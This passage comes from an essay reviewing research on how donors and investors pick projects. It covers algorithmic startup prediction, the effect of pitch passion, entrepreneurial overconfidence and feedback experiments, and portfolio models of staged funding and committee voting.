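The Nigerian results suggest that a donor could spend less time ranking proposals that have passed a first screening. Scores from the short initial application almost always predicted outcomes slightly better than scores for the full plan. The randomly chosen winners also had higher survival, sales and profits than the semi-finalists who missed out, so the grants helped without anyone picking the best recipients.

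### Where investors go wrong

An algorithm can also show which mistakes investors tend to make. In *Predictably Bad Investments* (2022), Diag Davenport studied more than 16,000 startups from leading accelerators or incubators, which are programmes that support new companies. Davenport trained a model on startups from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on those from 2014 to 2016 (LeCompte, *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*). An investment was "predictably bad" if its predicted return was lower than that of readily available alternatives, such as shares in large companies.

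About half of the investments were predictably bad, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022). These investments cost investors 10 percentage points of return, or more than $900 million. Only 5% of the startups the model rated as poor later went public, were acquired or raised a late funding round, according to Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments*.

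Davenport also compared what investors seemed to look for in their good and bad picks. Product details were more closely linked to the good picks, and founder details to the bad ones. The founder details included where founders had studied and how many board seats they held, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022). Davenport accepts that a founder's background matters, but argues that investors rely on it too much.

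Jang and Kaplan point out a serious problem with this evidence. Davenport used PitchBook's database, which describes companies and founders as they are now, not as they were when investors chose them. Suppose a founder joins three boards after her company takes off. A model that counts those board seats will seem to have predicted her success, when its data already partly reflected that success.

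*Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) used French administrative records, which include companies that venture capitalists didn't fund. It found that investors backed some companies that were predictably poor and didn't back others that were predictably good. Founders who were men, had attended elite schools or were based in Paris succeeded more often, but investors overestimated how much these traits mattered. The study doesn't identify which companies investors had considered, so some of the good companies they didn't fund may never have asked for money.

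Any advantage from algorithms may also fade as investors adopt them. Bissoto (2024) found that machine learning could improve startup selection, but that some investors already used it, which may be one reason success has become harder to predict. The more basic obstacle for most donors is that they don't have thousands of past projects with comparable results for a model to learn from.

### Passionate pitches

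Many venture capitalists are reluctant to use algorithms. Davenport told Chicago Booth Review that they insist on being in the room to see the passion in a founder's eyes. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) tested whether passion helps investors choose well. They collected 1,139 videos that startups made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to five US accelerators, including Y Combinator. Most lasted about a minute. Each accelerator offered a fixed amount in a given year, so its decision was yes or no.

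Hu and Ma used software to score the founders' faces, voices and words in each video. It checked ten frames per second for facial emotions such as happiness, anger and fear, and rated how excited and how positive the voices sounded. It also transcribed the speech and counted words that were positive, negative, warm or about ability. Hu and Ma then combined these measures into a single score for how positive the pitch was, using a statistical method that gives the most weight to features that vary together.

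The combined score mostly reflects tone of voice. Its loadings (correlation-like weights) were 0.91 for vocal excitement and 0.88 for vocal positivity, but only 0.08 for happy faces and 0.06 for warm words. Still, when people watched pairs of videos and said which was more positive, they agreed with the software about 90% of the time.

Accelerators funded 12.3% of startups whose pitches were in the most positive fifth, compared with 6.1% of those in the least positive fifth. A rise of one standard deviation in positivity, roughly the step from an average pitch to one more positive than five in six others, was associated with a chance of funding three percentage points higher. That is about a third of the average chance, 8.5%. The association shrank only slightly after adjusting for the founders' education, work history and earlier startups.

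Pitch delivery seemed to matter more for women than for men. The association between delivery and funding was about nine times as strong for women when Hu and Ma analysed all-female and all-male teams separately, and about four times as strong when they analysed them together. In mixed teams, only the men's delivery was clearly associated with funding.

Funded startups with more positive pitches later did worse. For each standard deviation increase in positivity, they were 8.9 percentage points less likely to raise another round of venture capital and 4.3 points less likely to still have a working website. They also had roughly 15% fewer employees. These results come from only 132 to 174 startups, depending on the measure.

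Funded startups with passionate pitches can do worse even if passion doesn't harm a company. Suppose an accelerator rates businesses from 1 to 10, adds two points for a passionate pitch, and funds any startup with a total of at least 9. A startup with a dull pitch needs a rating of 9 or 10, while one with a passionate pitch needs only a 7. If ratings are evenly spread, the funded businesses average 9.5 with dull pitches and 8.5 with passionate ones, even though passion is unrelated to quality. Hu and Ma prefer this kind of explanation, in which investors set a lower standard for passionate founders. A donor who responded by avoiding passionate applicants would be making a new mistake.

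The study also can't show whether passionate founders are more likely to build an enormous company, because most of the startups were too young to have gone public or been sold. Hu and Ma instead looked at the top tenth by funding and number of employees, and found either a negative relationship with passion or no clear one.

### Why passion persuades

To find out why positive pitches work, Hu and Ma ran an experiment with 102 management students at Yale who had taken a course in startup finance. Each student watched ten videos from a pool of 62, said whether they would invest, and estimated the startup's chance of surviving three years if it got funding. The students earned course points for choosing well and estimating accurately.

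When a pitch was one standard deviation more positive, students were 12.5 percentage points more likely to invest. They also put the startup's chance of survival 2 points higher, compared with an average estimate of 31%. But among the startups that got funding, those with more positive pitches were 11.7 points less likely to survive. This last figure is imprecise because it comes from part of a pool of only 62 startups.

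Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the students' bias to false beliefs and 18% to taste, a preference for positive founders even when students thought the odds were the same. The 82% is based on the whole 13.7-point gap between the students' beliefs and reality, but a positive pitch raised their estimates by only 2 points. By Hu and Ma's figures, that rise would make students about 4 points more likely to invest, and taste would add about 7. False beliefs therefore explain most of the difference between the students and a perfectly informed investor, but probably less than half of the extra investment that positive pitches attracted.

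Warmth and passion differ from overconfidence, since a founder can present a cautious forecast enthusiastically or an unrealistic one flatly. Hu and Ma didn't compare founders' forecasts with their results, so the study can't show whether overconfident founders raise more money or do worse with it. Founders who used more words about ability were less likely to get funding, which suggests that boasting may not help.

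The judges in Nigeria scored written plans without meeting the applicants, and their scores did not predict which businesses would do well. Donors could do the same to avoid being swayed by a pitch, but it may not help them pick winners.

### Overconfident investors

Investors may be overconfident about their ability to choose, which Davenport suggests is one reason they resist algorithms. Ben Amor and Kooli (2024), in *Does overconfidence affect venture capital firms' investment?*, built an index of overconfidence for US venture firms and compared it with their exits between 2000 and 2019. More overconfident firms raised new money sooner and exited their investments faster, and they exited more often through stock-market listings than through sales to other companies.

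Skilled investors would show the same pattern as bold ones, so the pattern alone doesn't show donors that bold funders get better results. A firm that chooses good companies will have more of them ready to go public and will find it easier to raise its next fund. Unless the index separates skill from overconfidence, it has the same weakness as the studies of executives who kept their stock options.

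Another problem is that Ben Amor and Kooli studied only investments that ended in a listing or a sale, so their study can't show whether overconfident investors have more listings per company backed. Suppose a cautious firm backs 20 companies, of which four list and six are sold. A reckless firm also backs 20, of which three list, one is sold and 16 close. Listings make up 75% of the reckless firm's exits but 40% of the cautious firm's, even though the cautious firm had more listings.

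A better test would compare investors' forecasts with what happened, as some grantmakers do with their own grants. If an investor gives each of 100 companies a 30% chance of success and only 12 succeed, she was overconfident about them, even if all 12 went public.

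## Experiments on feedback and overconfidence

Founders regularly find out whether their forecasts were right. If this feedback were enough to correct overconfidence, donors could expect repeat founders to make more realistic plans than newcomers. Experimenters can test whether feedback or training reduces overconfidence by choosing at random who receives it.

### Laboratory markets

The best-known laboratory experiment is Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Players chose whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants made money and the rest lost money. In some rounds the ranking was random, while in others it depended on skill, such as answering quiz questions. More players entered when skill decided the ranking, especially if they had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. These volunteers seemed to forget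 that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

Optimism should raise entry whether success depends on skill or luck, so comparing the two cases helps to separate it from overconfidence. Another experiment, *Optimism and Overconfidence* (2016), found that both lead people to overestimate their chances of a high payoff, so researchers who ignore optimism can exaggerate the role of overconfidence. Chen, Croson and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Learning and Overconfidence on Entrepreneurial Entry and Exit*, argue that it is premature to blame bias whenever too many people start businesses or keep them going too long.

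Overconfidence can also be useful. Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024), in *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, used easy and hard quizzes to change how able people thought they were. Overconfident people then put more effort into a team task, left less of the work to others and raised the team's revenue. But the task was designed so that effort raised revenue, whereas a founder can work hard on a product nobody wants.

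*The Discouraging Effect of Overconfidence* (Deck and Bregu, 2025) shows that overconfidence can make people give up too soon when they don't know whether success is possible.

Suppose an engineer wants to make a battery from a new material and thinks there is a 50% chance that it can be done. If it can, each attempt has a 20% chance of working, but she overrates herself and thinks the chance is 60%. Another attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 5% chance of success. After three failures, she reasons that someone as good as her would probably have succeeded by now. She puts the chance that the battery is possible at 6% and the chance that her next attempt will work below 4%, so she stops. With an accurate view of her ability, she would put those chances at 34% and 7%, and would continue until her fifth failure.

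Deck and Bregu's laboratory results broadly supported the theory, although participants were less willing to keep trying than it predicted. A donor who backs an overconfident founder for her persistence may therefore be disappointed if the project goes badly early on.

### A year of forecasts in Utah

Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, followed about 1,000 small firms in Utah for 13 months from March 2021. The typical firm was seven years old, had two employees besides its founder and took in about $15,000 a month. Each month, owners reported their recent revenue, forecast its growth over the next four weeks and gave a range they were 80% sure the growth would fall in.

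The researchers randomly assigned the firms to three groups. Owners in the control group made forecasts and tried to recall how far off their previous forecast had been. Owners in the reminder group saw the actual error instead. Owners in the exercise group saw the error and also had a set of questions to help them state and test hypotheses about their business.

During the first seven months, the control group's median forecast was 5 percentage points too high. Among firms at least seven years old, it was still 4 points too high, so years of experience had not removed the bias.

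One reason may be that monthly revenue is hard to predict. The average forecast in the control group missed by about 29 points in either direction. Across all the firms, errors had a standard deviation of about 39 points in the first month. If one owner's errors vary that much over time, she would need about 240 monthly forecasts, or 20 years' worth, before an average error of 5 points clearly stood out from chance. The researchers can detect the bias by pooling hundreds of firms, but an owner has only her own results.

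The owners' ranges were also too narrow, by about 56 percentage points. For example, an owner whose growth usually varied between −40% and +50% might have given a range from −10% to +24%. Yang and colleagues report this gap as 21 points because their formula divides the difference in width by 2.65 to turn it into a standard deviation.

Some of that gap may be reasonable, because the researchers compared each range with how much the firm's growth varied over the whole study, including changes the owner could foresee. A toy shop owner knows that sales will jump in December and fall in January, so she can give a fairly narrow range each month even though her growth varies widely over the year.

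Founders can also underestimate how large their businesses will be. *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (Dinlersoz and Ma, 2026) found that people who expected to open a business and did so typically ended up with more employees than they had predicted. But that group excludes people who expected to open a business and didn't, who may have been the most overconfident.

### Memory and blame

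Yang and colleagues suspected that owners stayed overconfident because they misremembered their errors, which psychologists call hindsight bias. When control-group owners recalled how far off their last forecast had been, the median answer was zero. Those who remembered smaller errors tended to overestimate more.

Showing owners their real errors didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. The reminder group overestimated growth by 0.4 points more than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The result doesn't rule out a useful effect. The control group overestimated growth by only 2.2 points on average over the full study, and the data are compatible with reminders cutting that by about half. There was also weak evidence that reminders slightly reduced owners' tendency to give ranges that were too narrow.

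The researchers argue that owners who could no longer forget their errors blamed outside causes instead. They counted an owner as shifting blame if she missed her forecast and blamed something outside the firm when the typical firm in her industry had beaten its own. In the reminder group, owners who shifted blame overestimated by about 38 points more than the others, while blame-shifting had no clear link with overestimation in the control group.

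This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers seem to have compared each excuse with the error it was meant to explain. Owners in the reminder group were explaining a real shortfall, so anyone who shifted blame had necessarily forecast too high. Owners in the control group were explaining a shortfall they remembered, which may not have happened. The link between excuses and errors could therefore be stronger in the reminder group even if reminders didn't change anyone's excuses.

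Blaming the outside world for a failure can lead to opposite mistakes. The engineer decides the battery is impossible and stops too soon, while a shop owner who blames a bad month on the weather may make the same forecast again.

Investors can also learn from a misleading selection of their results. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Odean and Smeets, 2026) found that people who more often sold investments at a gain were more overconfident about their skill. The researchers think investors judge themselves by the gains and losses they have realised rather than by their whole portfolio. Someone who sells her winners and keeps her losers would then judge herself mostly by her successes.

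### Testing hypotheses in Utah

Owners in the exercise group could write down a belief about their business that others in the industry didn't share, along with two plans for acting on it. They then stated what would have to be true for each plan to work and how they would test it. They also gave the most likely reason they might miss their next target. A month later, the researchers asked whether they had run any tests.

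One owner, whom the researchers call Olivia, made art and furniture from exotic woods but had too few customers. She thought that people might not have heard of her, her prices might be too high, or she might be making the wrong products. Facebook adverts brought in little business. Discounts tripled the revenue from some pieces, but she realised customers might only be responding to a temporary offer. Smaller, cheaper pieces sold consistently well, so she kept making them.

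Across the whole group, however, access to the exercise increased owners' overestimates of growth by 2.3 points relative to the control group, roughly doubling the average error. The difference shrank by about half a point a month. The researchers suggest that asking owners for an unusual belief encouraged them to trust it too much. But the exercise reduced overprecision by about 15%, perhaps because owners had to list what could go wrong.

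Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that testing hypotheses reduces overestimation. This depends on how they dealt with engagement. Owners chose how much of the exercise to do, and the keenest may have differed from the rest in other ways, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The researchers instead measured engagement by the length of owners' written answers and used a method called instrumental variables:

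effect of engagement = effect of access on overestimation ÷ effect of access on engagement

The method works well in simple cases. Suppose a school offers tutoring to a random half of its pupils, and half of those accept. If the offer raises the average score of the pupils who receive it by 2 points and does nothing for those who decline, tutoring must have raised the scores of those who accepted by an average of 4 points.

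In Utah, the researchers measured engagement with testing by subtracting the length of an owner's answers about theory from the length of her answer about tests. Owners wrote much more about theory, so access to the exercise lowered this measure by about one standard deviation. Dividing the 2.3-point increase in overestimation by a number close to −1 gives about −2.3, which is the same increase with the sign reversed and not evidence that testing reduces overestimation. To separate the effects of testing and theory, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some owners to do more of one than the other.

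Yang (2026) still listed the study as a working paper in a January 2026 CV, alongside a new field experiment on the same method.

The exercise appeared to raise profits only among owners who said their main goal was profit and growth, about 61% of the sample. Those who did the exercise earned an average of about $101,000 a month more than similar owners in the control group. The gains were concentrated among the most profitable firms. Among firms near the bottom of the profit range, they were less than $400 a month and could have been due to chance. But firms in the exercise group had higher revenue in the first month of the study, averaging $217,000 compared with $126,000 in the control group. This $91,000 difference is almost as large as the estimated gain in profit and could explain much of it.

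Yang and colleagues also suggest why competition doesn't drive overconfident owners out of business. Such owners work long hours, which raises their recorded profits because the accounts don't include the cost of their time. The median owner thought an extra hour of work was worth about $3 more than the free time it replaced. After the researchers corrected for overestimation, the same hour produced a loss of about $70. These figures depend on strong assumptions, including that owners misjudge profits by as much as they misjudge revenue.

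### Training founders to test their ideas

Researchers in Italy taught a similar method in a longer course. *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) covers two trials with a total of 382 founders of early-stage projects in Milan and Turin. All attended eight three-hour sessions and learned to use tools such as customer surveys and tests of alternative versions of a product. About half, chosen at random, also learned to state a theory of why their business should work, derive predictions from it and test them.

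For example, the founder of a laundry service might think that couples with long working hours can't collect their washing before the shops close. She predicts that at least half of these couples want a service with longer hours, then surveys them. If only a fifth do, she has to reconsider her theory. Writing down the 50% threshold beforehand makes it harder to treat a disappointing result as encouraging.

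Within 66 weeks, 45.3% of founders trained in the method had quit their projects, compared with 31.8% of the control group. The trained founders also lowered their estimates of their projects' value within the first eight weeks, while the control group's estimates fell mostly later.

Quitting more often is an improvement only if founders drop the right projects. Coali and colleagues checked whether trained founders dropped better projects than the control group did, and found no sign of it. About 1.2% of the projects dropped by trained founders had raised outside money, compared with 1.6% in the control group. Each percentage represents only one project, so the comparison provides almost no evidence either way.

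The researchers also asked two experts to score the founders' original pitches. Projects that trained founders dropped had scored no higher than those the control group dropped. But the experts may have been unable to recognise a good project, like the judges in the Nigerian contest. Projects that later raised money had averaged 40.4 out of 100, compared with 37.1 for the rest, and that gap could be due to chance. An earlier draft, *Understanding Probabilistic Reasoning in Entrepreneurship* (2021), found that under its most cautious assumptions, the loss from wrongly dropping good projects cancelled out the benefit of avoiding bad ones.

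The long-term results are more reassuring. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making as Bayesian Learning* (Novelli, 2026) reports that 75.8% of the trained founders' projects had ended by 2023, compared with 81.8% of the control group's. The difference could be chance, but if training had made many founders abandon projects that would otherwise have lasted, their projects should have survived less often than the control group's. Training seems mainly to have made founders quit sooner. Among the 282 founders whom the researchers interviewed again, those who were trained had also started more new projects since the course, an average of 0.8 each compared with 0.5 in the control group.

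### Changing course and earning more

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four trials with 759 firms. It included some of the Milan and Turin data, so the two studies aren't independent. Trained founders were 9.8 percentage points more likely to quit and did so 2.7 weeks earlier, according to Novelli, who worked on both studies. They were also 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical change to their business, rather than none or several. Camuffo and colleagues think the method makes founders doubt their ideas more but also search for better ones more efficiently.

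Among firms still active, those with trained founders earned more. Novelli reports an average advantage of €28,000 in the top quarter of cases and €492,000 in the top 5%. This is encouraging for donors looking for rare, large successes, but part of the advantage may exist only because trained founders had dropped more of their weak projects.

The gap in the Italian funding figures depends on which projects are counted. Among projects still active after 66 weeks, 20.2% of those with trained founders had raised outside money, compared with 9.9% in the control group. Among everyone who started the course, the figures are about 11.6% and 7.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

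Training can also come at the wrong time. Novelli describes a trial in which firms with an average level of development when the course began ended with 13% less revenue than the control group, while those with a clearly more developed business model ended with 38% more. Founders at the earlier stage seem to have rethought their basic plans, which delayed sales. The rethinking may pay off later, but a donor who judged the course by the first year's revenue would think it had harmed these firms.

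### Being told to stop

Sabrina Howell's *Learning from Feedback* (2021) studied startup competitions, only some of which told founders how they ranked. Low-ranked founders were more likely to abandon their venture if they learned their rank. The results suggest that many founders respond to negative feedback, although Howell compared different competitions rather than assigning feedback at random.

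Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit*, studied inventors who had asked a Canadian organisation to assess their ideas. Many kept spending time or money on an invention after the assessors advised them to stop, and the more optimistic inventors were more likely to keep spending. All of these inventors received the advice, so the study can't show how many more would have continued without it.

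A low rank in a competition may be easier to act on than a forecast error. A founder who missed her target can blame a bad month, but one who ranked near the bottom knows that others did better in front of the same judges. The ranking is only as reliable as those judges, though, and a founder who acts on an inaccurate ranking may abandon a good idea.

### What makes feedback useful

The trials suggest that founders learn more when they decide beforehand what a result would mean. In a Tanzanian trial that Novelli describes, founders who learned to state a theory before testing it did better than those who learned only to collect and evaluate evidence.

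Studying more evidence can even make overconfidence harder to correct. Simon and Kim, in *Two sources of overconfidence*, compared people who were equally overconfident about a possible venture. Those who had become overconfident by deliberately studying more evidence were less willing to revise their mistakes than those who were naturally overconfident. A donor shouldn't assume that a founder who has done a lot of market research will change her mind more easily.

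Incentives may also help. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Nicholas Bloom and others in which paying owners of online businesses up to $400 for accurate forecasts reduced their bias, while having them review past sales did not. Grant applicants usually have the opposite incentive, because a high forecast may help them win the grant. A donor could ask for a forecast after approving the grant and make clear that later funding won't depend on a high number.

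Founders also have to use what they learn. SDA Bocconi's *The Science of Navigating Business Uncertainty*, a summary of the 759-firm study, stresses that the effects depended on how fully founders adopted the method. A single workshop may therefore achieve little.

It is unclear how far these results apply to very ambitious ventures. Most of the Utah firms were small and got new sales figures every month. In the Italian trials, projects still active after 66 weeks had earned an average of €3,655, and two of the 382 had attracted early investment in return for shares. Someone developing a vaccine may wait years for a result as clear as a monthly sales figure. Coali and colleagues acknowledge that founders with very novel ideas may be unable to collect useful evidence at first and might do better to rely on theory alone.

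Quitting early is also riskier when a few projects produce most of the value. Suppose 1,000 projects each need another $1 million, and one of them would eventually be worth $1 billion. If training makes 120 more founders quit, it saves $120 million. But if they quit at random, there is a 12% chance that the billion-dollar project is among those dropped, so the expected loss is also $120 million. The training is worthwhile only if it makes founders less likely to drop the billion-dollar project than an ordinary one. The Italian trials can't show whether it does, because a group of 382 early-stage projects would probably not include such a valuable one.

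## Models of a portfolio of risky projects

Funders who can't reliably predict which projects will succeed can still decide how many to back, how many colleagues must approve each one, and when to stop funding it. Researchers have built formal models relevant to each of these decisions.

### Many small chances

A donor who counts on a few large successes may not get any. If every project has the same chance p of a large success, and one project's result doesn't affect another's, then:

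chance of no large success in n projects = (1 − p)ⁿ

About 6% of the startups that Kerr and colleagues studied returned more than five times the investment. The table shows the chance of having no large success at that rate, and at 1%, which might suit a donor with a much stricter definition of success.

| Chance of a large success per project | 10 projects | 30 projects | 50 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
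| 6% | 54% | 16% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |

At 6%, a donor needs 49 projects for a 95% chance of at least one large success. At 1%, she needs about 300.

Projects in the same field often succeed or fail together, which makes a portfolio riskier than the table suggests. Suppose a donor backs 50 projects in a new field. Each has a 10% chance of a large success if the field turns out to be promising and a 2% chance if it doesn't. If both cases are equally likely, each project's average chance is still 6%, but the chance of no large success in the portfolio rises from 5% to 18%.

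Spreading money over more projects makes the total good done more predictable without raising its expected value. Suppose each $1 million buys a 6% chance of doing $20 million worth of good. A donor with $50 million can expect to do $60 million worth of good whether she puts it all into one project or divides it among 50, if the one project can use the money equally well. But she has a 94% chance of achieving nothing with one project and a 5% chance with 50.

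Spreading money across more projects can even lower the expected value if the additional projects are less likely to succeed. Suppose only 20 projects each have a 6% chance of success, and the next 30 each have a 3% chance. Giving $2.5 million to each of the best 20 still does $60 million worth of good in expectation, while giving $1 million to each of the 50 does $42 million. Funding all 50 lowers the chance of achieving nothing from 29% to 12%, but a donor who considers only expected value would fund just the best 20.

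A heavy-tailed distribution also makes a donor's average result a poor guide to the quality of her strategy. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, looked at 8,603 US venture financings with known returns. At the seed stage, which is the earliest, at least three quarters returned nothing, and the top 1% returned at least 125 times the money invested.

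Suppose one project in 100 returns 125 times its cost and each of the others returns half its cost. The average return is then about 1.7 times cost. But 82% of donors who back 20 such projects will have no big success, and their average return will be 0.5 times cost. Most of the rest will have exactly one, and their average will be 6.7 times cost. No donor's average will be close to 1.7, so most will conclude that a good strategy is losing money, and a lucky minority will think it is far better than it is.

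Halving the typical error in an average normally takes four times as many cases. In their model, Malenko and colleagues assume that returns have such a heavy tail that one twice as large is only about 3.2 times as rare. Halving the error would then take more than five times as many cases.

### Paying for a test first

Staged funding can turn a losing bet into a good one. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is $100, so funding it loses $10 on average.

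Now suppose that a test gives a good result one time in ten. After a good result the project has a 10% chance of success, and after a bad one it has none. The overall chance is still 1%, but the funder pays the $110 only after a good result, when the project is worth $1,000 in expectation. She then gains $890 on average, and because this happens one time in ten, the test is worth paying for if it costs less than $89.

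Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) show in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that a test has value only if its result could change the funder's decision. The table applies their reasoning to the $110 project.

| Situation | Expected gain before paying for the test |
|---|---|
| The test works and the funder acts on it | $89 |
| Good results come half the time but raise the chance of success only to 2% | $45 |
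| The test reveals nothing, so the funder drops the project | $0 |
| The funder carries on after half of the bad results | $39.50 |
| The funder carries on after every bad result | −$10 |
| Half of the projects with good results can't raise the next $110 | $44.50 |

A funder who never stops a project after a bad test result makes the original losing bet and pays for the test as well. Testing also wastes money if she would back the project whatever the result. For example, if the project still had a 2% chance of success after a bad result, it would be worth $200 and cost $110, so she would go ahead.

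Organisations often find it hard to stop failing projects. Kerr and colleagues note that managers in large companies have careers tied to their projects, and that people can interpret a slightly negative result to suit themselves. Venture investors often bring in a new investor at each round so that an outsider also judges the company. A donor could ask someone who had no part in the first grant to decide on the second. An outside decision matters more when the founder is an optimist, since optimists tend to revise their expectations less after bad news.

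Some investors promise not to stop funding a project, because founders prefer that. The venture firm Founders Fund advertised that it had never removed a founder. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that such a promise changes which projects are worth starting. An investor who has made it should avoid the $110 project and choose a safer one. Donors who want to encourage bold projects by being patient with failure could therefore end up with cautious ones. They could avoid this by ending failing projects but remaining willing to fund the same person's next idea.

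Even a good result is worth little if nobody pays for the next stage. Investors call this danger financing risk. They can protect a startup from it by giving more money at the beginning, but then they have less to withhold if the results are bad. A donor who funds pilot projects and hopes that a government will pay for the rest has the same problem. She could ask before the pilot what result would persuade the government to pay.

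Testing also makes it cheaper to back many projects. Without a test, $11,000 pays for 100 of the $110 projects, and there is a 37% chance that none succeed. With a $40 test, each project costs $51 on average, because only one in ten goes on to receive the full $110. The same money then pays for about 215 projects, and the chance of no success falls to 12%.

When tests become cheaper, funders can attempt much larger projects. If the test in the example cost $55 instead of $89, the full project could cost up to $450 instead of $110 before the plan lost money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe the nuclear energy company TerraPower, whose engineers can test a reactor design on a supercomputer, while a physical test reactor can cost up to $4 billion.

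Cheaper tests also seem to reduce the value of a track record. After 2006, cloud computing made it much cheaper to try out some kinds of software company. In the industries that benefited, venture investors began backing younger founders and fewer repeat founders, according to research that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf summarise. If a donor can find out for $20,000 whether people will use a service, she needs to know less about its founder's past.

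A funder who backs many long shots should expect more failures, but also some larger successes. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that startups first funded during investment booms between 1984 and 2004 were more likely to fail. But those that went public were worth more than other startups that went public, and other inventors cited their patents more often. The researchers conclude that investors were taking bigger risks in those years, not only making worse choices.

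Kerr and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared startups that received venture money between 1986 and 1997 with other new firms of the same industry, age and size. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed firms had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed firms employed 3.6 times as many people as all the venture-backed firms had at the start, while the other survivors employed two thirds as many as their whole group had at the start. Staged funding may not explain this difference, since investors also chose firms they expected to grow.

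### Who gains from overconfidence

Overconfident founders can be useful to other people even when they do badly themselves. In *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, Bernardo and Welch (2001) modelled groups in which most people copy one another and so reveal nothing about what they know. Overconfident people act on their own information instead, so others can learn from what they do. But overconfident people also make more mistakes and die out faster.

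For example, suppose clinics choose one after another between two water filters. Each clinic runs a small trial that identifies the better filter two times in three. Each clinic can see which filter earlier clinics chose, but not their trial results. If the first two choose filter A, a third clinic whose trial favoured B should still choose A, because two trials outweigh one. Every later clinic reasons the same way, so its trial adds nothing to what the others know. The clinics settle on the worse filter 20% of the time, however many there are.

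Now suppose that overconfident managers run the next ten clinics, and that everyone knows they trust their own trials. Each chooses correctly 67% of the time, whereas copying would have been right 80% of the time. But later clinics can combine the ten extra trials with their own and choose correctly about 91% of the time. The overconfident clinics together make about 1.3 fewer correct choices than if they had copied, while each later clinic gains about 0.11. The total gain exceeds the loss after about a dozen later clinics have chosen.

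Group size matters in Bernardo and Welch's model too, as do the accuracy of people's own information and how overconfident they are. If each trial were right nine times in ten, the crowd would choose the worse filter only about 1% of the time, and overconfident managers would add very little. In a 1997 working paper with the same title, Bernardo and Welch add that the long-run share of overconfident people depends on the balance between how much they help their group and how much they harm themselves.

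The benefit depends on other people being able to see what the overconfident founders did, and on those founders having information of their own. Ten founders who confidently follow the same fashion reveal no more than one does. A donor who wants this benefit should publish what her grantees tried and how it went. She may not need overconfident founders, since she could pay a cautious founder to try an unpopular idea and publish the result.

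*Overconfidence and Diversification* describes another benefit. In its model, an employer who dislikes risk may prefer people who overrate the accuracy of their own information, because they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose ten grantees can follow an expert consensus that is right 70% of the time, or their own hunches, each of which is right 60% of the time. If they follow the consensus, an average of seven succeed, but there is a 30% chance that all ten fail. If they follow their hunches, an average of six succeed, and they almost never all fail. A donor who cares only about expected value should still prefer the consensus.

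In both models, overprecision benefits someone other than the overconfident person. By contrast, *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) reports the view that overconfidence helps people themselves, for example by making their bluffs more believable, which may deter a business rival but doesn't affect whether a vaccine works.

### Failure without overconfidence

Chen, Croson and colleagues warn against blaming bias too quickly. They built a simulation in which ordinary learning leads too many people to start companies and founders to quit too late. The key assumption is that people don't know beforehand how good they will be as founders and have to learn from imperfect evidence.

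A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people each have a business idea, and ten of the ideas are good. A good idea eventually earns its founder $1 million. A bad one costs its founder $50,000 a year, and each year there is a 50% chance that she finds out it is bad and stops. On average, a bad idea therefore lasts two years and loses $100,000. All 100 people know these odds, but not which ideas are good.

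The ten good ideas earn $10 million in total and the 90 bad ones lose $9 million, so each person gains $10,000 on average by trying. But 90% of the founders fail, and about 11 of them lose money for more than three years. Those 11 were right to continue until they learned that their ideas were bad, though they would look stubborn to an observer. Their chances had been improving every year, because founders with bad ideas kept dropping out.

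Overconfidence could produce nearly the same pattern. If only five of the 100 ideas were good, each person who tried would lose $45,000 on average. People who believed that ten were good would still try, and 95% of them would fail. An observer who saw only the failures could hardly tell these founders from the first group, even though these founders were wrong to try.

A donor therefore shouldn't treat a founder's failed project as a sign of poor judgement, or years of persistence as a sign of overconfidence. The example assumes that good ideas bring large rewards and that founders can close a bad business early. If each founder had to keep a bad business open for three years, the 90 bad ideas would lose $13.5 million and starting a business wouldn't be worthwhile.

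### One champion or a majority

Committees can reject the most valuable projects because those projects often look bad in some respects. Malenko and colleagues surveyed the 55 largest US venture firms about how their partners vote, and 35 replied. For seed investments, 60% let a single partner, or champion, go ahead even if the others disagreed. Another 30% allowed this unless someone vetoed the investment. Only 20% used a champion rule for the next stage, and even fewer did for mature companies, where most required broader agreement.

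The researchers explain this with a model in which a project's value is the sum of several features, such as its technology, market and team. Each partner can judge only one feature and votes yes or no. The best voting rule depends on whether the features have heavy-tailed values. Two people whose heights add up to four metres are probably both tall, but two people whose wealth adds up to $100 million are more likely to be one very rich person and one ordinary one, because wealth is heavy-tailed. If project features are like wealth, an enormous success will usually have one extraordinary feature and several mediocre ones, so most partners will vote against it.

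In the researchers' numerical example, five partners make 25 investments. The table shows their chance of finding at least one that returns more than ten times the money invested.

| Votes needed | Chance per investment | Chance in 25 investments |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 20.2% |
| Five of five | 0.65% | 15% |

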